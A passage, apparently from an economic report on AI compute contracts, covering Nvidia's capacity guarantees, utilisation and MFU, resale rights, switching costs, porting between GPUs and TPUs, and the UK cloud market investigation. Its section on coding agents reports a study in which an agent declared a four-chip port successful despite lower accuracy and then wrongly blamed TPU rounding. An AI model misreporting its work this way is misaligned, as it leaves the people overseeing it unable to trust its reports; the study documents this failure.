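The revenue share affects when a cloud will take capacity away from Nvidia. If *s* is Nvidia's share, the cloud gains by selling to someone else only when

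*(1 − s) × the other customer's price > Nvidia's price*

If the share is 10% and Nvidia pays $12 million, the other customer has to offer more than $13.3 million to make the sale worthwhile for the cloud. If it offered $13 million, the cloud would be better off leaving the capacity with Nvidia, even though the other customer would pay more.

The cloud companies hold the more valuable right in both arrangements, because they have a minimum price in a slump and can sell for more in a boom. Nvidia benefits mostly outside the capacity contract, since the cloud companies buy its equipment and lenders are more willing to finance them. Guaranteeing that minimum is risky for Nvidia, because it would have to pay the most when demand for AI computing was weak and it was selling the fewest chips.

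These agreements are a small part of the total in The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. That total, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains, consists of $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion of investments. The $164.5 billion matches four items in Nvidia's accounts:

| Nvidia's promise | Maximum | What Nvidia gets in return |
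|---|---|---|
| To buy capacity from AI clouds | $36 billion | Chip sales, use of the capacity until the cloud sells it, and possibly a share of revenue |
| To lease data centres it expects to pass on to others | $20 billion | Buildings in which customers can put its chips |
| To cover AI clouds' building leases if they default | $3.5 billion | Customers that can get a building |
| To cover part of OpenAI's leases in Ohio if it defaults | $105 billion | A site reserved for Nvidia equipment |

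Only the $36 billion is a promise to buy computing capacity. Almost two thirds of the $164.5 billion supports OpenAI, which isn't a neocloud. The $36 billion may also include the CoreWeave contract, so adding the two could double-count it.

In exchange for the Ohio guarantee, the site will host only Nvidia's AI infrastructure, with limited exceptions, even though Nvidia will neither own nor rent the capacity. OpenAI's affiliate will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of IT power there from the developer SB Energy in nine phases, each for 20 years. OpenAI has therefore given up much of its freedom to choose chips at the site. The restriction could last through several generations of chips, even if a competitor's chips become better than Nvidia's.

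Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee would cover only about 62% of the cost of 4,250 megawatts over 20 years, which comes to $170 billion at 22V Research's price of $2 million per megawatt-year for a powered building. Nvidia says that the guarantee excludes some of the tenant's obligations, shrinks during each lease, and ends if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating. Each phase generally has to open before its guarantee takes effect, and Nvidia expects the first in its 2029 financial year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, says that financing, land, power and chip purchases must also be under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

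### Scoring a contract

A simple way to compare bundles is to score each right as 2 if the buyer clearly has it, 1 if the buyer has it with significant limits, and 0 if the buyer doesn't have it. A question mark means the public terms don't give enough information to assign a score.

| Right | Anthropic at SpaceX | Nvidia at the AI clouds | Amazon's on-demand customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole use of particular chips | 2 | ? | 0 |
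| Priority in a shortage | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice of purposes and users | ? | 1 | 1 |
| Choice between training and serving | ? | ? | 2 |
| Resale or subletting | ? | ? | 0 |
| Protection from recall or suspension | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remedy for outages | ? | ? | 1 |
| Possible total | 5–13 | 1–9 | 5 |

Anthropic has priority on the chips only until SpaceX takes them back, so it scores 2 for priority but 1 for protection from recall.

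The totals are crude because they count every right equally. A developer that expects to use every chip may not care about resale, and one that is launching a product may care most about priority. The width of the range is more informative because it shows how much is unknown. Amazon's standard terms are public, so its customers' score is exact, while more than half of the rights in the much larger SpaceX contracts are unknown to outsiders.

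### From contracted chips to useful work

Rights describe what a buyer could do with its capacity. A chain of ratios can measure what it does:

*useful share = (delivered ÷ contracted) × (allocated ÷ delivered) × (busy ÷ allocated) × (useful ÷ busy)*

Delivered capacity is installed and working. Allocated capacity has been assigned to a team or task. Busy capacity is currently running something, and useful capacity is the part of the chips' rated speed used for the model's own calculations.

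Suppose a developer contracts for 100,000 GPUs.

| Stage | Assumed ratio | GPUs, or the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted | | 100,000 |
| Delivered | 80% | 80,000 |
| Allocated | 90% | 72,000 |
| Busy | 85% | 61,200 |
| Useful | 40% | 24,480 |

The developer gets the output of about 24,500 GPUs running at their rated speed. If it pays $3 an hour for each delivered GPU, each GPU-hour of output at rated speed costs it $9.80. Better software that raised the last ratio from 40% to 45% would give it 12.5% more output, as much as it would gain from another 10,000 delivered GPUs.

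The last ratio is called model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.) For training,

*MFU = (tokens processed per second × operations per token) ÷ (number of chips × rated operations per second)*

A token is a short piece of text, and training takes about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that the training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3 had 405 billion parameters, so it needed about 2.43 trillion operations per token. Its 16,384 H100s were rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second each. At 2.7 million tokens a second,

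*(2.7 million × 2.43 trillion) ÷ (16,384 × 989 trillion) ≈ 40%*

which is within the 38% to 43% that Meta reported. Google had reached 46% with PaLM, an earlier model, in 2022.

MFU has to be calculated from the chip's rating for the type of arithmetic the job uses. An H100's 8-bit rating, which Epoch AI uses to calculate H100-equivalents, is twice its 16-bit rating, so a training run that scores 40% against the 16-bit rating would score only 20% against the 8-bit one. A low MFU can also be normal when a developer serves a model, because chips that generate text one token at a time are often idle while they wait for data from memory.

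Public data on the earlier ratios are incomplete. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 80% of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025 was in operation, and 69% of Google's. These percentages are reasonable stand-ins for the delivery ratio, but they leave out contracts for chips that manufacturers haven't yet sold.

Suppliers tend to give much higher utilisation figures for the middle of the chain. In Nvidia (2025), Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that "cloud GPUs are sold out". This means that customers had reserved them, but not necessarily that they kept them busy. According to Longport, Kress went further and called Nvidia's installed base of GPUs fully utilised. Nvidia knows how many chips it sells, but most of them run in other companies' data centres, so it may not know how heavily they are used.

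In *Aegaeon* (2025), Xiang and colleagues found that 17.7% of the GPUs in a marketplace for AI models run by Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, served only 1.35% of requests, because Alibaba had set GPUs aside for models that few people used. By letting several models share each GPU, the researchers cut the number needed for one group of models from 1,192 to 213. All 1,192 had been allocated, so the share of GPUs allocated would not have revealed the waste. Alibaba's marketplace had an unusually large number of unpopular models, and a developer with a few popular ones should waste much less capacity.

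Busy time can also overstate how heavily a GPU is used. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports the share of time in which a GPU was running at least one program, so it can show 100% while the GPU uses a small part of its processing power. A busy ratio is therefore not very informative without the model FLOPs utilization (MFU).

### What is the right to resell worth?

A buyer that can't fill its capacity may want to let someone else use it. As a rough guide, for each hour under contract,

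*value of the resale right = chance that the hour is spare × (resale price − cost of selling)*

Suppose a developer pays $3 an hour and there is a 30% chance that it won't need a given hour. If it can resell the hour for $2.50 and selling costs 12% of that price, the right to resell is worth 66 cents, or 22% of the contract price. But if the developer has spare hours mainly when the whole industry does, the resale price might be $1, and the right would be worth only 26 cents.

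Past rental prices indicate what a subtenant might pay. According to Epoch AI, one-year H100 rentals cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and later fell to the low $2s. A developer that signed a longer contract at $3 and no longer needed the chips a year later could have recovered around 70% of its rent by subletting, before selling costs. Without the right to sublet, it would have recovered nothing. In the 2026 shortage, when rents were rising, it might have made a profit by subletting.

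The direct way to measure the value of the right to resell is to compare two quotes for the same chips, dates and customer, one with that right and one without. Large suppliers don't publish such pairs, but Amazon's price list allows a similar comparison for ordinary cloud machines. Customers can resell "standard" reservations on a marketplace, where Amazon keeps 12% of the upfront price. They can't resell "convertible" reservations, but they can exchange them for other types of machine. Amazon advertises savings of up to 72% on standard reservations and up to 66% on convertible ones. At those maximum discounts, a convertible reservation costs 21% more. This is probably because the right to exchange is worth more than the right to resell, so the comparison doesn't show the value of either right on its own.

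Specialist markets for AI chips make resale easier. The San Francisco Compute Company, for example, runs a marketplace where customers can buy GPU time for short periods and sell time they no longer need. Price indices help buyers and sellers agree on a fair rate. The data firm Silicon Data launched a daily index of H100 rental prices in 2025.

An index also makes futures possible. A compute future is a contract that pays the difference between an agreed price and the index on a later date. The start-up Ornn has developed such contracts. Suppose a developer expects to have a million spare GPU-hours next year and sells futures on them at $3 an hour. If the index falls to $2, the futures pay the developer $1 million, which makes up for the lower rent it can get from a subtenant.

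Futures prices can also supply the expected resale price in the formula above. However, futures only partly replace the right to sublet. A developer without that right can use them to protect itself against a fall in prices, but its spare chips still stand idle. An index may also be a poor match for the price of a particular cluster. For example, no single price per GPU-hour would have described both of SpaceX's contracts.

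### Why chips stand idle

A low busy ratio can mean waste, but a developer may also need spare chips for peak demand. Suppose a chatbot needs 100,000 GPUs at its busiest hour and 60,000 on average. A fleet big enough for the peak has an average busy ratio of 60%. Cutting the fleet to 60,000 GPUs would raise the ratio but leave customers waiting whenever demand was above average.

The developer can reduce its idle hours if the contract lets it use the chips for other purposes. A right to switch between serving and training lets it run research at night, and a right to resell lets it rent out hours it can predict it won't need. An analyst should therefore check the contract before criticising the 60% figure. If the contract forbids both switching and reselling, the idle hours result from its terms and are little evidence of how well the developer manages its fleet.

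A company might also hold capacity to keep it from a rival, which is hard to detect from the ratios. If it left the chips idle, the ratios would look the same as if it were keeping a reserve. It could also run work of little value on them, since an extra hour costs it nothing until it has used its minimum purchase. Its busy ratio would then be close to 100%, and its MFU could also be high.

A company's response to offers to rent its spare hours would be better evidence. A company that is keeping a reserve should refuse offers for the afternoon peak but accept a good price for the night. If it rents the night hours to a drug company but refuses the same price from a rival AI developer, it may be trying to exclude the rival. It could still have an honest reason, such as a fear that the rival's engineers would learn about its systems. This test works only where the contract allows subletting.

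## What it costs an AI developer to change provider

A provider has little power over a developer that could easily move to another provider. Ownership, binding minimum commitments and usage rights all matter less if a developer can move its work in a month at small expense than if moving would cost it billions.

### What counts as a switching cost

A buyer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to make it again for a new one (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006, *Coordination and Lock-In*). *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) explains how these costs can make identical products different to a customer who has already bought one of them. It lists learning costs, transaction costs and "artificial" costs that sellers create, for example by offering discounts for repeat purchases.

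An AI developer that changes cloud provider may have to retrain its engineers, copy its data and give up discounts. It pays only once for its engineers to learn to program Google's TPUs, because they will still know how if it leaves Google and later returns. But it has to pay to copy its data every time it moves. Unlike the other two costs, a lost discount uses up nobody's time or equipment, because the developer loses money that the provider keeps.

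A developer can also have reasons to stay that aren't switching costs. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether the same reason would influence a new customer with the same needs but no existing provider.

| Reason for staying | Example | Would it influence a new customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | The developer would have to rewrite its software for another provider's chips | No, because a new customer has to write software for either provider |
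| Price difference | Other providers charge more | Yes |
| Search cost | Getting quotes from other providers takes months | Yes, because a new customer has to search too |
| Preference | The current provider's chips suit the developer's models better | Yes |

A switching cost doesn't always make the customer pay more in total. Suppose two providers can each supply a cluster for $900 million a year, and moving between them costs $100 million. In the second year, the current provider can charge almost $1 billion without losing the customer. Both providers know this in advance, so they compete for the customer by offering the first year for $800 million. The customer pays about $1.8 billion over the two years, the same as if moving were free.

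Farrell and Klemperer warn that this result is fragile, and on balance they expect switching costs to raise prices. In a compute shortage, providers can fill their data centres without offering a low price first, so a customer might pay the high price later without having had the low one. Fixing the price for several years protects the customer until the contract ends.

### The switching price

For an AI developer, the switching price is a sum:

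*switching price = remaining payments it can't avoid − value recovered by using or reselling the old capacity + data transfer + rewriting and testing software + running two systems at once + lost discounts and prepayments + output lost while waiting for new capacity*

The remaining payments are included because a developer that leaves has to pay two providers for the same work. If both charge the same rate, its extra cost is whatever it still owes the old one. If they charge different rates, the developer should compare the saving with the switching price:

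*move if the total saving from the new provider's lower price > switching price*

Some switching costs are easy to count twice. If a developer runs both systems for three months, the old system's rent for those months may already be counted in its remaining payments. While the developer waits for new capacity, it loses output but pays no rent to the new provider, so the cost of waiting is the value of the lost output minus that rent. The remaining payments should also cover only the contract's binding period, not its full stated term.

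### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer rents 100 megawatts at $12 million per megawatt-year under a contract that has three years left and does not allow early termination. It therefore owes $3.6 billion, or $100 million a month. It also stores 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data with the provider, which charges $0.05 a gigabyte to move it out.

The developer plans to leave its old provider after three months. Until then, it runs its normal work on the old cluster while engineers prepare the software on a small test cluster at the new provider.

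| Item | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining payments | 100 megawatts × $12 million × 3 years | $3,600 million |
| Continued use of the old cluster | 3 months × $100 million | −$300 million |
| Data transfer | 50 million gigabytes × $0.05 | $2.5 million |
| Rewriting and testing | 120 engineers × half a year × $1 million a year | $60 million |
| Test cluster | 10 megawatts × 3 months × $1 million | $30 million |
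| Unused prepaid credits | Assumed | $7.5 million |
| Switching price without resale | | $3,400 million |

The data-transfer fee is less than 0.1% of the total. Copying the data could be a bigger inconvenience than the fee, since 50 petabytes would take 46 days over a connection of 100 gigabits per second.

At this switching price, the developer shouldn't leave even if the new provider offered its capacity for free. Free capacity would save it $3.3 billion over the remaining 33 months, which is $100 million less than the cost of moving.

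The right to resell changes the result. Suppose the developer can sublet the old cluster for the last 33 months. Suppose also that the new capacity might arrive late, and that each month without it costs $150 million, made up of $250 million of lost output less $100 million of rent the developer doesn't have to pay. Then

*switching price = $3,400 million − 33 × monthly resale income + $150 million × months of waiting*

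| Resale price per megawatt-year, after selling costs | No wait | Six-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| No right to resell | $3,400 million | $4,300 million |
| $6 million | $1,750 million | $2,650 million |
| $10.8 million | $430 million | $1,330 million |
| $15.6 million | −$890 million | $10 million |

At a resale price of $10.8 million and with no wait, the developer should move if the new provider charges at least 13% less than the old one. If the resale price is above about $12.4 million, the switching price is negative. The contract is then an asset, because it entitles the developer to pay $12 million for capacity that other companies would pay more for.

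A developer can lose money by leaving even when its switching price is negative. If other customers would pay $15.6 million, the new provider probably charges about that much too. The developer would then gain $890 million by leaving but pay $990 million more for the replacement, making it $100 million worse off. It would profit only if it needed less compute or had found an unusually cheap replacement.

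The figures for a developer with no right to resell are also too high when market prices have risen. The provider could then re-let the cluster at a higher price, so it would probably be willing to end the contract early. The right to resell is most valuable when the market price is below the contract price but still well above zero, because the provider then wants to keep the developer in the contract.

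The developer can avoid the cost of waiting if it keeps the old cluster until the new one is ready. It loses output mainly when someone else decides when it must leave. If the provider took the cluster back at the end of the three months, the developer would owe no further rent, but a six-month gap would cost it $900 million on top of the $100 million for the move. Under a contract that either side can end early, like Anthropic's with SpaceX, a developer can therefore leave cheaply when it chooses to, but faces a much larger cost if the provider ends the contract before a replacement is ready.

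The $250 million of monthly output is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on which work stops. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Revenue in that period was $16.3 billion, so each dollar spent on compute for serving brought in at least $5.50. A developer that lost a cluster would therefore pause research before it turned customers away, and the lost progress on its next model is hard to value in dollars.

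### What ties software to a chip

The $60 million for rewriting and testing depends on whether the developer changes chip type as well as provider. If it moves from one cloud's Nvidia GPUs to another's, most of its software will still work. If it moves from GPUs to TPUs, it has to adapt a lot of software, even if it rents both from Google.

Developers usually write a model in a framework, a library that turns mathematical operations into work for the chip. PyTorch is the usual choice on GPUs, and Google uses its own framework, JAX. The chip carries out each operation with a kernel, a small program written to use the chip's memory and processors efficiently. Kernels on Nvidia's chips rely on CUDA, the company's programming platform.

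VentureBeat's *How Google's TPUs are reshaping the economics of large-scale AI* describes the common view that Nvidia's CUDA software is a "moat" because companies that have built their systems on it find it too expensive to leave. SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* credits the moat less to Nvidia's own engineers than to the millions of outside developers who have contributed to CUDA. A company that leaves CUDA gives up their ready-made kernels and has to find or write replacements.

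TPUs also need a different style of programming. *How to migrate From Nvidia GPU to Google TPU* (qihqi, 2026), written by an engineer with three years' experience of bringing PyTorch users to TPUs, explains that PyTorch usually sends operations to a GPU one at a time. On a TPU, a compiler called XLA first translates a series of operations into a single program. XLA compiles the program for data of a particular size, so a longer batch of text can force it to compile again.

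Amazon's Trainium chip has its own compiler and kernels, and Amazon is making most of this software open source. SemiAnalysis reports that expert engineers at Amazon and Anthropic like to program Trainium's cores individually or in pairs, but that most researchers would want to treat eight cores as one. Amazon planned to add support for groups of eight only in mid-2026, so the chip at first suited companies that already had such experts.

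The next table shows what a developer can keep when it moves from GPUs to TPUs. It draws on qihqi's account and SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*.

| Layer | What it does | After a move to TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Model mathematics | Defines the model's calculations | Mostly carries over |
| Request scheduling | Groups users' requests so that chips stay busy | Carries over in common serving programs |
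| Training loop | Feeds in data and updates the model | Needs changes to avoid repeated compiling |
| Distribution | Divides work among many chips | Often needs rewriting |
| Memory tricks | Make the most of a GPU's memory | Need rewriting or removing |
| Kernels | Carry out individual operations quickly | Need replacing and tuning |

This list is getting shorter. In March 2026, qihqi wrote that a version of PyTorch that worked the same way on TPUs as on GPUs "simply does not exist". Two weeks later, Google's *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) described software intended to provide one, which Google and Meta made open source in October. It is meant to let developers move a program to TPUs by changing only the device name to "tpu". Google engineers also report that vLLM, a popular program for running models, can use unchanged PyTorch model definitions on TPUs.

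Even then, a program that works may run slowly. Basile and colleagues often see models whose attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, work with 64 numbers at a time. Current TPUs are most efficient with 128 or 256. A developer can change this number in its next model, but would have to do some retraining to change it in an existing one.

A careful port has five steps:

1. Engineers get the program to run, replacing any commands that only work on Nvidia's chips.
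2. They check that the new chip is doing the work, because some software quietly passes unsupported operations to the computer's ordinary processor.
3. They run the same job on the old and new chips and compare the results.
4. They tune the slow parts and compare the results again.
5. They repeat the comparison on a cluster of the intended size, because some errors appear only when several chips share the work.

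### What migrations have cost

Tuning code for a new chip can matter more than rewriting it. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel for attention that runs on both Nvidia and AMD chips. The generic version reached 19.7% of the performance of the best existing kernel. Improving the algorithm and tuning its settings raised this to 105.9%. Attention is only one of a model's operations, so a whole model would lose less speed than this without tuning.

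Suppose that after a move, the 100-megawatt developer's chips do useful work at 30% of their rated speed, down from 40%. The developer would need 133 megawatts to do the same work, at an extra cost of $400 million a year. If engineers closed the gap steadily over six months, the developer would lose about $100 million, more than the $60 million it spent on their pay. If they never closed it, the new chips would cost more for each unit of useful work, and the price comparison should include that lasting loss.

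Google has published unusually detailed figures on changing frameworks. It wants to move thousands of models from TensorFlow, an older framework, to JAX. In *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration from TensorFlow*, Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026) estimate that this would take hundreds of engineer-years by hand. They built a system of AI agents in which one plans the work, another divides it up and a third writes and tests the code. The system made migrating complex YouTube models 6.4 to 8 times as fast. According to Google Cloud, a job that took several engineer-months now takes a few weeks, followed by expert review.

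These models didn't have to change chips, but the project is relevant because qihqi argues that moving to TPUs mostly means moving to JAX. JAX also runs on GPUs, so a developer can switch to JAX first, compare both versions on the same machine, and change chips later.

The Google project also shows how switching frameworks can introduce errors. Both frameworks offer an operation that rescales data and adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The constant defaults to 0.001 in TensorFlow and 0.00001 in the JAX library that Google uses. If an engineer copied the operation without setting the constant, the new program would run normally but give slightly different answers.

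Learning to use a different type of chip can take a small team a lot of time. Tong and Zheng (2026) report in *Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia* that their group spent thousands of hours over two years debugging, measuring and optimising training runs on TPUs. At roughly 2,000 working hours a year, that is at least a year's work for one full-time employee, though some of it would have been necessary on any chip.

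### Can AI agents do the porting?

*From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) tests how well a current AI agent can port software between chips. The researchers asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move ten research projects written in PyTorch for Nvidia GPUs to TPUs. They then checked its results against runs of the original code.

Eight of the ten projects still worked as intended after the move. The typical port cost $9.74 in AI usage and took 1.88 hours, not counting the time the agent spent waiting. People had to step in 2.4 times per project on average, and the agent typically needed six or seven attempts. Of its 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of the failures produced no error message. Most often the program ran far too slowly, for example because XLA kept recompiling it.

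One silent failure came from a separate test in which the agent moved a project to four TPU chips. The program finished normally and the agent reported success, but the model's accuracy was 84.89%, compared with 86.53% on the GPU. Each chip calculates an adjustment to the model, called a gradient. On the four TPUs, a software library limited the size of the gradients before they were averaged, and this order probably caused the lower accuracy.

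The order affects how much the model changes. Suppose the four gradients are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the limit is 1. Their average is 1, which is within the limit, so the model changes by 1. If each chip applies the limit before averaging, the gradients become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the model changes by only 0.25. Accuracy was 86.54% on a single TPU chip, where this couldn't happen. Asked to explain the problem, the agent blamed the TPU's rounding, but the single chip rounded numbers in the same way.

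Among the nine projects that ran to completion, a training run on the TPU cost between 0.47 and 3.6 times as much as on the GPU. The choice of software also mattered. Sun and colleagues trained one small language model in three ways:

| | Nvidia L4 GPU | TPU with older PyTorch software | TPU with TorchTPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3.68 hours | 2.44 hours | 1.98 hours |
| Cost of the run | $3.14 | $2.93 | $2.37 |
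| Accuracy | 81.39% | 81.80% | 81.23% |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be chance, since the researchers trained the model only once in each way.

Changing provider would probably take an AI developer more work than these results suggest. All ten projects fitted on one small chip, while a frontier model runs on thousands, and the four-chip failure suggests that errors become harder to spot as a cluster grows. However, the agent worked with little preparation, and a developer with its own testing tools could catch more of the agent's mistakes.

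Agents are also less reliable on less common chips. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on writing kernels for 110 operations on six kinds of chip. One agent, AutoKernel, wrote correct kernels for 87% of the operations on Nvidia's chip but only 25% on a chip from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. One reason may be that the code AI models are trained on is mostly written for CUDA, according to *KForge* (2026). If so, agents help more with a move to a well-documented chip such as the TPU than to a newcomer's chip.

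Cheaper porting would do little to lower the 100-megawatt developer's switching price. If agents did all the rewriting for free, the price without resale would fall from $3,400 million to $3,340 million. The developer would still need the test cluster to compare results on real chips.

Porting matters more to small customers because the work doesn't shrink in proportion to the contract. A company that rents one megawatt for three years at the same rate pays $36 million. If porting took 20 engineers half a year, it would cost $10 million, or 28% of the rent. Sun and colleagues cite a field study of Huawei's AI chips in which engineering cost more than the hardware. Whether such a company switches might depend on having an agent that can do most of the porting.

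### Three chip families at Anthropic

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic (2026) says this lets it match each job to the most suitable chip and makes its service more resilient. It has therefore learned much of what it needs to move between them. When it rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 in May 2026, for example, it didn't need to port Claude first because it already had software for Nvidia's GPUs.

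But Anthropic has to keep all three versions working. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish switching costs from "shopping costs", which a customer incurs by using several suppliers at once. For Anthropic, these include optimising separately for each type of chip and checking every infrastructure change on all of them, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

In August 2025, Anthropic changed the code that chooses the next word in Claude's answers. On TPUs, this exposed a fault in the XLA compiler that sometimes made a quick search for the most likely words return completely wrong results. The fault was hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic withdrew the new code from one model after about ten days and from another after about eighteen. It also replaced the quick search with an exact one,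 which was slightly less efficient.

Another of the three problems in the postmortem also affected only TPU servers. A faulty setting put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. The third problem, which sent some requests to the wrong group of servers, was unrelated to the type of chip. A company that used a single type of chip would still have faults, but it would have fewer combinations to test.

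Using several types of chip is therefore partly a way of paying the switching cost in advance, with a yearly charge for upkeep. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the developer is to need to move suddenly:

*worthwhile if yearly upkeep < yearly chance of a sudden move × cost that readiness would save*

In the worked example, suppose that having the software ready would save $60 million of rewriting and four months of lost output at $150 million a month, or $660 million in total. If upkeep cost $33 million a year, keeping the software ready would pay for itself at any chance of a sudden move above 5% a year. Anthropic also benefits in years when it doesn't have to move, because it can buy whichever chips are available or cheap.

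The developer gets this saving only if the new provider has chips available and software is the only obstacle to switching. A version of Claude that runs on TPUs doesn't help Anthropic if a shortage leaves Google with no TPUs to spare. It also doesn't reduce the minimum payments that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

### Leaving entirely or moving the next job

A developer rarely moves all its work at once. More often, it decides where to put the next job. If the developer in the worked example has no right to resell and wants to move only 20 megawatts of work, it keeps its prepaid credits, but otherwise the port costs as much as before.

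| What the developer moves | Rent for chips it no longer uses | Cost of the move itself | Switching price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 megawatts | $3,300 million | $100 million | $3,400 million |
| 20 megawatts of existing work | $660 million | $92.5 million | $752.5 million |
| 20 megawatts of new work, with software for one type of chip | Nothing | $92.5 million | $92.5 million |
| 20 megawatts of new work, with software for both types | Nothing | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

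The first job a developer sends to a new type of chip is expensive because the software has to be ported. Later jobs can use the same port, so the switching cost for new work is then almost zero. For existing work, most of the switching cost is the rent the developer still owes its old provider under a minimum payment commitment.

A developer can therefore be unable to leave any of its providers but still be free to choose among them for its next job. Anthropic is close to this position, but much of its future growth is already under contract. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, its projected annual payments average about three times its annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though some of the payments are conditional. If its needs grow more slowly than these payments, it may have few new jobs to place outside its existing contracts.

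## Exit fees, spending discounts and the rules on leaving a cloud

British and European regulators have spent several years trying to make it easier to leave a cloud provider, mostly with ordinary customers such as retailers, banks and hospitals in mind. These customers rarely owe billions in minimum payments, so two smaller costs matter more to them. One is the egress fee, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud. The other is the discount a customer loses by taking some of its spending elsewhere.

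### What it costs to take data out

Amazon's list prices for sending data from its Virginia data centres to the internet have changed little in years. The first 100 gigabytes each month are free.

| Data sent out in a month | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| First 10 terabytes | $0.09 |
| Next 40 terabytes | $0.085 |
| Next 100 terabytes | $0.07 |
| Anything above 150 terabytes | $0.05 |

Moving a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) in one month therefore costs about

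*$900 + $3,400 + $7,000 + $42,500 = $53,800*

which is roughly what Amazon charges to store the same data for two and a half months. Microsoft's rates are almost the same, and Google's start at about $0.12. None of the three charges for data coming in.

A customer that leaves pays these fees once, but one that uses two clouds side by side pays them every month. A retailer that keeps its sales records with Amazon and sends 200 terabytes a month to Google for analysis would pay Amazon $13,800 a month, or about $166,000 a year, on top of Google's price for the analysis.

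According to the *Summary of final decision* (2025) from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, egress fees are a particular obstacle for smaller customers and for those that store a lot of data, because they pay the most in fees relative to their total cloud spending.

### Discounts that make a small move expensive

Large customers often promise to spend a minimum amount with one provider in return for a lower price. Suppose a company has work that would cost $10 million a year at list prices. Its provider takes 5% off the whole bill if the company commits to $6 million a year, measured at list prices, and 12% off if it commits to $9 million. The company takes the larger discount, then considers moving $2 million of the work to a rival.

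| What the company does | Its bill from the first provider | What it saves there |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all its work in place | $8.80 million | |
| Moves $2 million of work when the contract ends, and takes the 5% discount | $7.60 million | $1.20 million |
| Moves $2 million of work during the contract, and pays the minimum | $7.92 million | $0.88 million |

The company gets only 12% off, but to win work with a list price of $2 million at the end of the contract, the rival must charge less than $1.20 million, a discount of over 40%. During the contract, it must offer more than 56% off. If the rival could take over all the work when the contract ended, it would only have to beat 12%. Committed-spend discounts are therefore hardest on a rival that can compete for only part of a customer's work. Ofcom worried in 2023 that these discounts encouraged customers to use a single provider for most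 or all of their needs.

How much this matters depends on how much of its demand the customer has committed. The CMA's *Appendix V The impact of CSAs on competition a qualitative analysis* compares customers' total demand with their commitments. In the example the ratio is 10 ÷ 9, or 1.11, so the company can move only a tenth of its work before it falls short of its commitment. If it had committed to $5 million, the ratio would be 2 and it could move half.

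### What the CMA investigated

Ofcom referred the cloud market to the CMA on 5 October 2023. Four members of the CMA's panel investigated basic computing and storage (infrastructure services) and the tools for building and running applications (platform services). They published provisional findings in January 2025 and their final decision on 31 July, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*.

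The group had unusually good data on how many customers use several clouds. According to the CMA's *Appendix I Prevalence of multi cloud*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google gave it customers' names and annual spending for 2020 to 2023. The group could therefore count the customers who appeared on more than one list, rather than rely on customers' own understanding of "multi-cloud".

The evidence on why customers stay is weaker. The group commissioned interviews asking large British customers what had made switching difficult, and some didn't name egress fees as a deciding factor. The CMA's *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* suggests that other barriers may explain this, and that the fees may have affected these customers anyway. That is possible, but such answers can't show how many customers would leave if the fees alone were removed.

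The CMA put 2024 market shares in ranges to protect confidential figures. They cover the UK and the European Economic Area.

| Provider | Infrastructure services | Platform services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

The CMA also found that less than 1% of customers switch provider each year, so up to about 5% might switch over five years. This rate counts customers rather than money, which gives a start-up the same weight as a bank. It also doesn't count adding a second provider as switching. Large customers add a second provider more often, though most still spend the bulk of their money with one. A low switching rate could mean that customers are trapped or that they are satisfied, so the CMA also had to examine the barriers to switching.

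| Practice or barrier | Did the CMA find that it harms competition? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Egress fees | Yes | They discourage switching and the use of several clouds, and give rivals less reason to compete for each other's customers |
| Technical differences | Yes | Customers can't easily compare, replace or combine services, and staff skills don't transfer well |
| Committed-spend discounts | Not in their current form | Rivals can profitably compete against them |
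| Free credits for customers | Not at present | The credits could do harm if they grew or covered more |
| Microsoft's software licensing | Yes | Microsoft charges Amazon and Google more for some software than it charges some of its own cloud customers |

The finding on discounts rests partly on economic analysis by Amazon, the largest provider of such discounts. The CMA's *Appendix U* describes a quantitative test that built on this analysis but modelled some parts differently. The CMA thought the results largely applied to Microsoft too. The finding is consistent with the example above, because a rival that needs to offer 40% off can still make a profit if its costs are low enough or if it can win more than a fifth of the customer's work.

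### How the companies replied

Amazon called the proposed action unwarranted and said the CMA had ignored clear evidence of strong competition. Microsoft said the cloud market had never been so dynamic and complained that the recommendations left out Google. Google had campaigned against Microsoft's licensing practices and welcomed the finding against them.

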